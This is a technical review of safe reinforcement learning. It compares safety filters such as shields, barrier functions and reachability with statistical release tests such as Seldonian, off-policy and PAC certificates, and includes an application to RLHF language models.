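An action can make a crash certain well before the crash happens. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². It needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop. If it starts braking only 8 m from the wall, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even with full braking. A filter that only detected collisions would react too late.

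The safe set contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. For the car, these are the combinations of distance D and speed v with D ≥ v²/10. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and chooses a new action every 0.2 seconds. If it is 12 m from the wall, holding its speed for one step takes it to 10 m, which is just enough room, so the filter allows it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave it 9.96 m from the wall at a speed that requires 10.8 m, so the filter blocks it. At 11 m, even holding its speed would leave too little room. Full braking keeps the car in the safe set from any state inside it, so the filter always has a safe action to use.

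In general, an action is safe if every state that might follow it lies in the safe set. Oh and colleagues prove that any policy that starts outside this set has a positive probability of failing. A policy is therefore certain to avoid failure from every state in the set only if it never takes an unsafe action there. A filter that blocks exactly the unsafe actions excludes no such policy, so it causes no conservatism loss.

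This definition is demanding because it covers "every state that might follow", so an outcome with a probability of one in a million counts as much as a likely one. If the car's brakes occasionally slow it at only 4 m/s², the car must always leave 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, the safe set may be empty, and Krasowski and colleagues accept that hard guarantees generally cannot be achieved then.

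### Shields

A shield is a filter that a program constructs automatically from a finite model and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Part of the rule is

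G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100) ∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

where G means "always" and each X means "one step later". The last part requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps.

The program builds the shield as follows:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a finite diagram that tracks whether the system has broken the rule.
2. Describe everything the tank might do in a second automaton, which can be much coarser than the real tank.
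3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses the water level and the controller then chooses the valve setting. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Find the states from which the controller can obey the rule for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each of these states, allow only the actions that are certain to lead to another such state.

The states found in the fourth step are the safe set of the finite model. The shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flowed out. Nobody had to specify this limit, because it follows from the rule and the model.

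Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only when necessary, given its model of the environment. For every blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which the agent would have a positive probability of breaking the rule later, whatever it did next. The real environment may be less dangerous, so a shield with a coarse model can still block safe actions and cause a conservatism loss.

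Experiments with a shield, which checks each action before it is executed, show little sign that it reduces task performance. In a water tank task, agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded agents found it much sooner. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield, while the unshielded version was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield tracked a submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. The shield prevented every violation and left the agent's performance unchanged. In a small grid world, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum reward, but a shielded agent did.

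These are small problems, or problems in which a few variables determine what is safe. Krasowski and colleagues note that the work of building such an automaton grows exponentially with the number of discrete states. Robots and vehicles have continuous positions and speeds, so control engineers usually build filters for them directly from equations of motion.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state that is zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. For the car, a suitable choice is the room left over after an emergency stop, h = D − v²/10. The filter limits how fast h may fall. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Control Barrier Functions*, every state must offer at least one action u that satisfies

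ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero, so it may not fall at all, and the system cannot cross.

Earlier methods' requirement that ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the safe set was far too strict. At 10 m/s, the car's h changes at a rate of −10 − 2a, where a is its acceleration. This rate reaches zero only under full braking, so the car would have to brake fully even a kilometre from the wall. With α(h) = 5h, the car may hold its speed at 12 m from the wall, but at 11 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more.

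The choice of α also affects performance. With α(h) = h, the car would have to brake at 2.5 m/s² while still 15 m away, even though holding its speed for another step would be safe. Both choices of α prevent the crash, but α(h) = h gives a lower return.

When the agent proposes an action that breaks the inequality, the filter looks for the nearest action that satisfies it. For many mechanical systems this is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every time step. Finding h is difficult. Distance to the wall wouldn't work as h, because it is still positive at 8 m, when the crash is already inevitable. Ames and colleagues describe a way to construct h from an emergency manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving. The value of h in a state is the smallest safety margin the system would have during the manoeuvre. For the car, with full braking as the manoeuvre,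 this calculation gives exactly D − v²/10.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used the same idea on a modified F-16 fighter jet. The emergency manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, and the filter mixed it with the pilot's commands:

executed command = (1 − w) × pilot's command + w × emergency command

The weight w is 1 at the boundary of the safe set and falls towards zero deep inside it. In September 2024, test pilots tried to break altitude limits, enter forbidden airspace and exceed a limit of 4 g. The filter completed all 14 tests, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude and airspace limits.

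The tests did not involve reinforcement learning, but the pilots were a good substitute for an untrustworthy policy, and the filter did not need a model of what they would do. The filter was imperfect in both ways that matter for learning agents. It let the measured load exceed its limit by fractions of a g because it used a simplified model of the aircraft's response. It also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, which Singletary and colleagues acknowledge is conservative.

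### Predictive filters

At every step, a predictive filter searches for a plan that starts with the proposed action and ends somewhere known to be safe, so it doesn't need a formula for the whole safe set. For the car, the plan must end with the car stopped in front of the wall. Krasowski and colleagues describe a common version, which solves an optimisation problem to find the action closest to the proposed one that can start such a plan. The filter executes only the first action of the plan and repeats the search at the next step. If it finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one, which still leads to safety.

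The length of the plan limits what the agent may do. A car at 10 m/s needs two seconds to stop. If the filter plans only one second ahead, it can verify a stop only from 5 m/s or less, so it will hold the car to about that speed even on an empty road.

A safety filter that plans ahead also depends on predictions. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small deviations from the model can make it fail and put the system at risk. They add a second optimisation problem with softened constraints, which always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

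### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a contest between the controller and a disturbance, such as wind, that always does the most harm possible. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over disturbances, min over actions, max over time, of the violation

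The violation is zero while the system obeys its constraints and positive otherwise. The safe set is the set of states where V is zero. If the car's violation is how far it overshoots the wall in meters, V is 2 when the car is 8 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, because it needs 10 m to stop.

The standard method divides the state space into a grid and calculates V by working backwards in time. With 100 grid points per dimension, the car's two dimensions, distance and speed, require 10,000 points, but a system with six dimensions requires a trillion. Ganai and colleagues report that six dimensions is the practical limit. Newer methods train a neural network to estimate V and have handled states with more than 100 dimensions. However, the estimate can be wrong, so a filter that relies on it loses its guarantee unless someone verifies the estimate.

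### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues classify filters by how they handle unsafe actions. If the car is 11 m from the wall and the agent proposes to hold its speed, a filter that uses replacement substitutes an action that need not resemble the proposal, typically full braking at 5 m/s². Projection substitutes the nearest safe action, braking at about 2.44 m/s². Masking removes every action gentler than that before the agent chooses, so the agent can't propose to hold its speed.

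Replacement demands the least, because the filter only has to check one proposal and have one fallback ready. Projection needs a way to measure the distance between actions, which may be impossible when the actions are separate options such as "open" and "close". Masking needs the whole set of safe actions at every step. If the filter can verify only one or two of them in time, the agent has too little choice to learn the task properly.

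Some designs give the agent more influence over the replacement action. In one version of the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield executes the first safe one. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the only agent to find the best path ranked three actions and received no penalty for proposing unsafe ones.

The designer must also decide whether the agent should attribute the reward after a correction to its own proposal or to the action that the filter executed, and whether to add a penalty for needing correction. If the agent attributes the reward to its proposal, it may never learn that the proposal was unsafe. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the agent stops making them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield in place after training in both cases.

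*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) distinguishes two ways of including a filter in training. The designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent experiences the consequences of corrected actions, or as part of the policy, so the policy itself is safe. The choice affects learning when the filter maps several proposed actions to the same executed action. In the main theorem on filters and performance, the filter is part of the environment.

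### The theorem of Oh and colleagues

Many researchers assumed that a filter must reduce the return an agent can eventually reach. Alshiekh and colleagues argued that learning algorithms still converge behind a shield, because the environment and the shield together form an ordinary decision process. Their argument did not settle whether the best policy behind the filter is as good as the best policy that never fails. Oh and colleagues answered this question for a perfect filter in a paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

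Let φ(s, a) be the action the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. The filter is perfect if two conditions hold in every state of the largest safe set:

1. φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The filtered decision process is the environment as the agent interacts with it through this filter. When the agent proposes action a in state s, it receives the reward r(s, φ(s, a)), and φ(s, a) produces the next state. The agent doesn't need any information about the filter.

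Training must start in the safe set, rewards must have a limit, and the environment and the filter must not change over time. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three claims:

1. The system never leaves the safe set, whatever policies the agent tries during training.
2. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary decision processes with discounted, bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one.
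3. If a policy is within ε of the best return in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a safe policy within ε of the best return that any never-failing policy can achieve.

The first claim holds because every executed action leads back into the safe set. The second holds because the filtered process is itself an ordinary decision process. For the third, compare the equations for the highest achievable value of a state:

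Filtered process: V(s) = max over all actions a of r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(next state)]

Never-failing policies: V(s) = max over safe actions a of r(s, a) + γE[V(next state)]

The first condition ensures that the filter executes only safe actions, and the second ensures that the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. The maximum in both equations therefore covers the same set of executed actions, so the equations are identical. They have only one solution because γ is below 1, so the best values are equal.

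The delivery robot shows why the filter's choice of substitute doesn't affect the long-run return. A perfect filter blocks the short route. If it makes the robot wait at the depot instead, the robot learns to propose the long route and earns 6. If it substitutes the long route, the robot earns 6 whichever route it proposes, so it may keep proposing the short one indefinitely. In that case, removing the filter after training would make the robot unsafe.

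The theorem doesn't count the constraint loss, which here is the 4 that the short route would have added, and it doesn't cover how long training takes. Under the second claim, an algorithm keeps any convergence guarantee it already has, provided that conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold behind the filter. Oh and colleagues' examples include Q-learning with a table of values and an idealised form of soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm for continuous actions. An agent with a large neural network may settle on a worse policy, with or without a filter.

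### How much the perfect filter assumes

The first condition is enough to make the agent safe, so the claim about performance depends on the second. If a filter permits only safe actions but not all of them, then by the same argument the agent can reach the best return available with the permitted actions. For example, if a delivery robot's filter can verify only that waiting is safe, the robot converges to a return of 0, however well it learns.

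To meet the second condition, a filter needs the exact boundary of the safe set. This boundary is easy to compute for a car approaching a wall, but grid-based reachability can compute it only for systems with up to about six dimensions. The practical alternatives usually block some safe actions. A shield may use a coarse model, a barrier function may cause early braking, and a predictive filter may use too short a horizon.

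Oh and colleagues' result requires the most permissive safe filter possible, although they summarise it as applying to a "sufficiently permissive" filter. The theorem gives no bound on the performance lost with a slightly less permissive one. Blocking a single action may not affect performance, or it may close the only safe route to the goal.

The theorem moves the hard part of the problem from learning the task to building the filter. It is still useful because it shows that any long-run loss beyond the constraint loss must come from the filter's imperfections or the learning algorithm, which engineers can work on separately. It doesn't show that a filter they can build today will avoid reducing the return.

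### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues also tested practical filters, using a simulated two-wheel-drive car in Safety Gymnasium. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive quickly along the edge of a circle while staying inside the wall. The car's sensors supplied 72 numbers at each step in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many to calculate the safe set exactly.

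The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid failure, together with a neural network that estimated how safe each state was. They used these in two filters:

- The value-based filter consulted the network's estimate and switched to the fallback policy if the proposed action looked unsafe.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a stop without a failure.

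The researchers trained the task policy using soft actor-critic, with one of these filters checking each action. For comparison, they also trained soft actor-critic without a filter and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the budget method designed to stay close to its limit at every update. They ran each method with five random seeds.

| Method | Violations in training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
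|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based filter | None | About equal to unfiltered soft actor-critic | Highest |
| Value-based filter | Some, but fewer than either unfiltered method | About equal to unfiltered soft actor-critic | About equal to unfiltered soft actor-critic |
| Soft actor-critic, no filter | Most on Circle, second most on Goal | Close to both filtered versions | Below the rollout-based filter |
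| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower at first, equal after longer training | Very low at first, still below the rollout-based filter after longer training |

*Results on the Car agent, from Oh and colleagues.*

The comparison with unfiltered soft actor-critic is the most informative, because only the filter differs. Filtering did not noticeably reduce performance on Goal, and the rollout-based filter improved both learning speed and final return on Circle. A filter can't raise the highest return the environment allows, so this gain must come from a smaller learning loss. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting time on collisions with the wall, which happen often when a car tries to circle at high speed.

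CPO's slow progress in these tests is weak evidence against cost budgets. Soft actor-critic stores and reuses past experience, while CPO collects a new batch of episodes for every update, so CPO would need more data even if safety played no part. The CPO network was also smaller, with 64 units in each hidden layer compared with 256.

The tasks also favoured filtering. Every violation ended the episode, so even the unfiltered agent lost future reward when it crashed. Earning a high reward therefore already required staying safe, and the constraint loss was probably small. The gap between filtered and unfiltered agents would be larger in a task where a dangerous shortcut earns more reward, as it does for the delivery robot.

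Neither filter met the definition of a perfect filter. The value-based filter sometimes let an unsafe action through because of errors in the neural network. The rollout-based filter was safe, but it could reject a safe action if its particular fallback policy failed to stop the car within 100 steps. The experiments therefore show that an imperfect filter can preserve the return on two simple tasks, a result that doesn't follow from the theorem.

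The count of zero violations covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy was trained beforehand for two million steps in simulation, while the task policy trained for 100,000 steps on the Goal task and 150,000 on Circle. An engineer could reuse the fallback policy for many tasks in the same environment, but would still need somewhere to train it where failures do no damage.

The zero also depends on a simulator, because the filter in Safety Gymnasium can run the environment forwards to test an action. A real robot must rely on a model that may be wrong. Finally, the filter needs a state that is certain to remain safe. The simulated car is safe once it stops, because the pillars and the wall don't move. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, which is why the F-16 needed a turn as its emergency manoeuvre, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. Krasowski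 and colleagues report that engineers often settle for a weaker requirement in such cases, under which unavoidable collisions caused by others don't count as the agent's failures.

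## The case for testing the trained policy before release

Researchers who favour a release test treat the trained policy as a black box and judge it only by its results on fresh data. They accept a small, stated chance of error because they then need to know much less about the system than they would to build a safety filter. An engineer can write down how a car brakes, but not exactly how one patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin, so a safety filter for insulin doses would have no reliable model to work from.

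The test is also valid however training went. If the delivery robot's training stopped at an update where the policy always takes the short route, the robot would have about 100 collisions in 2,000 test trips, and the limit of 0.02 allows only 40. The policy would fail the test whether the cause was a badly tuned multiplier, a bug in the code or bad luck.

The procedure guarantees that the probability of releasing a policy whose average cost is too high is at most δ. The usual baseline for performance is the policy already in use, which stays in place if the new one fails the test.

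### The Seldonian framework

Thomas and colleagues named their framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies δ and g, the measure of undesirable behaviour that must not exceed zero. For the delivery robot, g is the expected cost minus 0.02. The user only has to recognise undesirable behaviour in a record of what happened, such as a day with dangerously low blood sugar, and doesn't need to know how likely each policy is to cause it. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

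1. Split the data at random into a set for choosing a policy and a set for testing it.
2. Use the first set to choose one candidate, the policy with the highest estimated return among those likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second set to compute an upper bound U that exceeds the candidate's true g with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ 0. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

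The algorithm can release an unacceptable policy only if g is above zero while its upper bound, U, is zero or below. This means the bound has failed, which happens with probability at most δ. The argument requires that the test data play no part in choosing the candidate. A search through thousands of policies tends to find one that looks safe partly by luck on the data used for the search, and only fresh data can reveal this.

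The same luck is why the second step, candidate selection, is deliberately pessimistic. If it chose the policy with the highest return among those that just met the limit on the first set, that policy would usually fail on the second. Candidate selection therefore predicts the test result and widens the predicted margin.

In the insulin experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a detailed simulator of human metabolism to compare their Seldonian algorithm with a similar one that had no safety test. The algorithm without the test often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. Across 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a treatment, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

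Many versions of the test are only approximately valid. A common choice is Student's t-test, which gives

U = average of g on the test data + t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the n test results, and t is about 1.65 for a large sample and δ = 0.05. The formula assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is nearly true for large samples but never exactly true for collisions. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions quasi-Seldonian.

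With 2,000 test trips, the t-test lets the delivery robot pass with up to 30 collisions. A policy with a true cost of 0.02 has about a 6% chance of doing that well, slightly more than the intended 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that costs have known limits, keeps that chance within 5% but is far stricter. Even with no collisions in 2,000 trips, its upper bound is 0.027, so no policy could pass.

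Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed a forerunner of the framework that could run repeatedly to improve a policy in stages. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected the 2015 paper's bound on the probability of any error over k rounds from 2δ to kδ. If a team tests ten candidates in turn with δ = 0.05, the corrected bound guarantees only that the chance of releasing at least one bad policy is at most 50%.

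### How much return the test gives up

Suppose the delivery robot currently takes the long route on every trip and earns 6. The best policy within the budget takes the short route on 40% of trips, which puts it exactly at the limit, so it would almost always fail the test. A more cautious candidate would earn less but pass more often.

| Share of short trips | Return if released | Chance of passing | Average return, counting failures |
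|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.6 | 6% | 6.10 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 55% | 6.66 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 86% | 6.86 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 99% | 6.79 |
| 10% | 6.4 | Almost 100% | 6.40 |

*The delivery robot with a cost limit of 0.02 and a t-test on 2,000 trips at 95% confidence. If a candidate fails, the robot keeps taking the long route.*

Of these candidates, the one with 25% short trips does best on average. Because of the test, the robot then earns about 0.74 less than the 7.6 it could safely earn. Most of this conservatism loss comes from choosing a cautious candidate, and the rest comes from the 14% of cases in which a safe candidate fails the test and the robot keeps its old policy.

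More test data would reduce the conservatism loss, because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of trips. But if the data come from a fixed stock, holding back more trips for the test leaves fewer for finding a good policy, which increases the learning loss.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes an algorithm that falls back on the old policy only where the data are too sparse to judge an alternative. "Safe" here means earning no less than the old policy, with high probability. On randomly generated problems, the algorithm beat existing methods on both safety and average return.

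### The arithmetic of rare failures

Testing becomes expensive when the acceptable failure rate is very low. If a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05. For small p, that value is approximately

p = ln(1/0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 300 operations can claim only that the death rate is probably below 1%.

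The same rule gives the length of a release test:

| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes needed without a failure, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

A modest safety requirement takes few episodes to check. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating black-box policies, needs only about 45 episodes without a failure to show with 90% confidence that a policy fails less than 5% of the time. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact calculation for results that are either a success or a failure.

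These figures assume no failures during the test. A single failure raises the number of episodes needed to rule out a rate of one in a thousand from about 3,000 to 4,700, and a second raises it to 6,300. The test must also be much longer when the policy's failure rate is close to the limit. With a limit of 0.02, a policy with a measured collision rate of 0.015 passes after about 1,600 trips, but one with a rate of 0.019 needs about 50,000.

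To pass reliably, a policy must be much safer than the level the test certifies. Suppose the test certifies a failure rate of one in 1,000 by requiring 3,000 episodes without a failure. A policy that fails once in 3,000 episodes will pass only 37% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must fail less than once in about 58,000 episodes, which is 58 times safer than the certified rate. Where extra safety reduces reward, a designer who wants to be confident of passing has to accept a lower return.

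RAND, an American research institute, applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate with 95% confidence a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Combining testing with proof can reduce the number of test episodes needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers a program that must fail less than once in a billion runs. If a proof rules out failure except in a region that accounts for a fraction w of runs, the total failure rate is w times the rate inside that region. If the proof covers 99.9% of runs, the rate inside the remaining region only has to be below one in a million. Showing this takes about 3 million runs there without a failure, instead of 3 billion overall. The same calculation applies to a policy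 if a formal method can verify its behaviour in most situations.

### Testing a policy without running it

Testing a new policy on the real system can cause the accidents that the test is meant to prevent. The robot's 25% candidate, for example, would have about 25 collisions in 2,000 real trips. Off-policy evaluation avoids this by using records of the old policy to estimate how the new one would perform.

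The standard technique, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. The weight of an episode is a product over its T steps:

w = π_new(a₁|s₁)/π_old(a₁|s₁) × … × π_new(a_T|s_T)/π_old(a_T|s_T)

where π(a|s) is the probability that a policy chooses action a in state s. Suppose the old policy takes the short route on 10% of trips, and the candidate would take it on 25%. Each recorded short trip then counts 0.25/0.10 = 2.5 times, and each long trip counts 0.75/0.90 = 0.83 times. The weighted average of the recorded outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's average outcome, with no model of the streets or the traffic. However, the old policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If the robot had never used the short route, its records would contain no information about it.

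Long episodes make the estimate less precise because the ratios multiply. For the delivery robot, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.10 × 2.5² + 0.90 × 0.83² = 1.25. If each trip involved 20 independent decisions of this kind, the average squared weight would be 1.25²⁰, or about 87. With 100 decisions, it would be about 5 billion. A few episodes with enormous weights would then dominate the estimate, and the data needed for a given precision would grow roughly in proportion to the average squared weight.

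Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how loose confidence bounds on weighted returns can be. They recorded 100,000 episodes of 20 steps each in a simple simulation of a car climbing out of a valley. Returns ranged from 0 to 1, but a single weighted return could in theory reach about 2.5 billion, though the largest they observed was 316. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the theoretical maximum, so it gave a lower bound of about −5.8 million, far below the minimum possible return of 0.

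They solved this by capping the weighted returns. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cap and the rest to compute the bound, which came to 0.154, close to the estimated return of 0.191. A designer can bound the probability of a collision in the same way, by computing a lower bound on the share of trips without one.

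They also applied the method to online advertising, using a simulator built from the records of a large company's website. The new policy raised the share of advertisements that users clicked from about 0.38% to 0.43%. It took 2 million recorded episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that much data fairly quickly. Few robots could collect as much, and *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) concludes that the data requirement rules out such confidence bounds in robotics. It favours approximate bounds from bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the same data.

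Better estimators don't remove the problem in general. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the amount of data needed can double with every extra step, even with a popular variant of importance sampling designed to have lower variance. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) studies newer estimators that exploit the structure of the decision process. It finds conditions under which their variance grows only polynomially with the number of steps, but also shows that for episodes of fixed length they aren't always better than ordinary importance sampling.

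### A release test for language models

Language models largely avoid this difficulty because developers usually treat a whole response as a single action and can run a candidate model on test prompts without exposing users to its responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applied the Seldonian framework to language models.

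Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses that people prefer, as predicted by a reward model that has learned from human comparisons. The new method, HC-RLHF, follows an earlier one called Safe RLHF in training a separate cost model on judgements of which of two responses is more harmful. It then has two stages:

1. Train the language model to maximise reward, subject to average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ, where τ is the chosen limit.
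2. Score the trained model's responses to held-out prompts with the cost model. Release the language model only if a t-test puts the upper bound on its average cost at or below τ.

The factor K makes the first stage pessimistic by combining four times the uncertainty of a training batch with twice the uncertainty of the final test. Chittepu and colleagues chose these multiples by experiment. They enforce the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, so the method trains the policy under a cost budget and relies on the final test for the safety guarantee.

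The experiments compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF by using each to train three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. When the cost model rated both methods' responses as safe, the reward model scored the HC-RLHF response higher in 70% of cases for LLaMA3.2-3B and 92% for Qwen2.5-3B. GPT-4 also compared LLaMA3.2-3B's responses to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF response more helpful in 55 cases and the Safe RLHF response more helpful in 30. For harmlessness, it favored HC-RLHF in 46 cases and Safe RLHF in 29.

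As with the filtered car in Safety Gymnasium, a stricter requirement can't raise the best attainable reward, so the gain in helpfulness must come from a smaller learning loss or from chance. The experiments don't show which.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and never obtained an unsafe model. With no failures in 30 trials, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 10%. This is just enough to support the claim, although the trials were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed its safety test, so the safe results came from the pessimistic training, and these trials don't show how well the test rejects an unsafe model.

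In another experiment, they lowered the cost limit in steps from 0 to −12, using 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the test. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five limits, while Safe RLHF failed at the two strictest. They ran each setting only once.

The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, not harm itself. If the cost model gives a dangerous response a low score, the response counts as safe in both training and testing. The limit of zero is also somewhat arbitrary. Comparisons between responses determine only the differences between their costs, so adding 5 to every cost would fit the human judgements equally well. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out.

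Even with a perfect cost model, the test would limit only the average cost, so many harmless responses could offset a few very harmful ones. The t-test adds a small approximation error, and the theorem assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test.

### Conformal and PAC certificates

A released policy may face many different tasks, as when a robot works in a new warehouse each month. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) gives a certificate that, with confidence 1 − δ, the policy reaches a required average performance on at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks. This is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. It applies to any trained policy, and the number of tests doesn't depend on how many variables describe the state.

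The method samples tasks at random and runs the policy many times on each. The runs give a lower confidence bound on performance for each task, and the theorem combines these bounds while allowing for the chance that a few of them are wrong.

In a navigation problem, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks, with 1,000 runs each, and a 99% confidence level. They also tested simulated walking and running robots and an agent that followed logical instructions. In every case, the certificate held when they checked it against 10 million further runs, and it was close to the true level of safety. However, because 200 tasks is a small sample, the theorem certifies only about 93% of new tasks at their settings, even if the policy passes all 200.

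The certificate also covers average performance within a task, so a policy can pass and still fail badly in some episodes. Schnitzer and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee suitable for a warehouse robot that can recover from an occasional slip, but not for medical decisions, where a single failure may be unacceptable. Certifying performance in the next episode requires a new task for every test run, because repeated runs on one task are not independent evidence about other tasks.

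Other certificates bound the loss of performance. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes certificates that give, after each training episode, an upper bound on how far the current policy's return might fall below the best possible. An engineer can release the policy once this bound is small enough. Researchers have shown how to compute these certificates efficiently for problems with few enough states to list in a table.

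Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold that will hold for the next case with a chosen probability. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) uses them to limit the rate of "false go" decisions, in which an unsafe policy passes. It calibrates the decision on earlier policies and assumes that the new policy is statistically interchangeable with them. *DEPLOY-RL* acknowledges that selection bias breaks this assumption. This is a serious restriction because developers normally submit the policy that looked best in training.

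Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, address both selection bias and the cost of falling back on the old policy. Their method starts from a policy already known to be safe and uses its data to decide how far the agent may move towards a new one. The released policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

min(π_new(a|s), β × π_safe(a|s))

A very small β gives the safe policy and a large β gives the new one. Suppose the delivery robot's safe policy takes the short route on 10% of trips and the new policy takes it on 40%. With β = 2, the two terms are 0.2 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one, so the robot takes the short route on 25% of trips.

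The method raises β gradually and reweights the safe policy's data at each value to estimate the risk. It stops before a cautious version of this estimate exceeds the user's tolerance α. The theorem limits the expected loss to α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen β would change if one observation were different. This guarantee remains valid for the policy that the procedure selects. However, the exact calculation is too slow to use, so the practical version approximates the weights.

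Prinster and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem resembling biological molecule design, in which a language model proposes sequences and some are infeasible. Without risk control, more than 80% of proposals soon became infeasible. With moderate control, the model performed slightly better, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. But this benefit appeared only when α, the permitted share of infeasible proposals, was above 0.6. Such a high limit may be acceptable when a failure wastes computation, but not when it injures someone. In a separate test on choosing training data, the method kept the violation rate at a stricter limit of 0.2 and sometimes still improved accuracy.

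## Whether an average cost budget keeps individual episodes safe

Researchers also disagree about cost budgets because some failures waste something and others injure someone. A budget limits only the average cost, so researchers measure the safety of individual episodes separately, usually by the safety probability, which is the share of episodes without an unsafe event. The experiments measure this share in simulation and compare returns on the same tasks, but none of them guarantees a safety probability.

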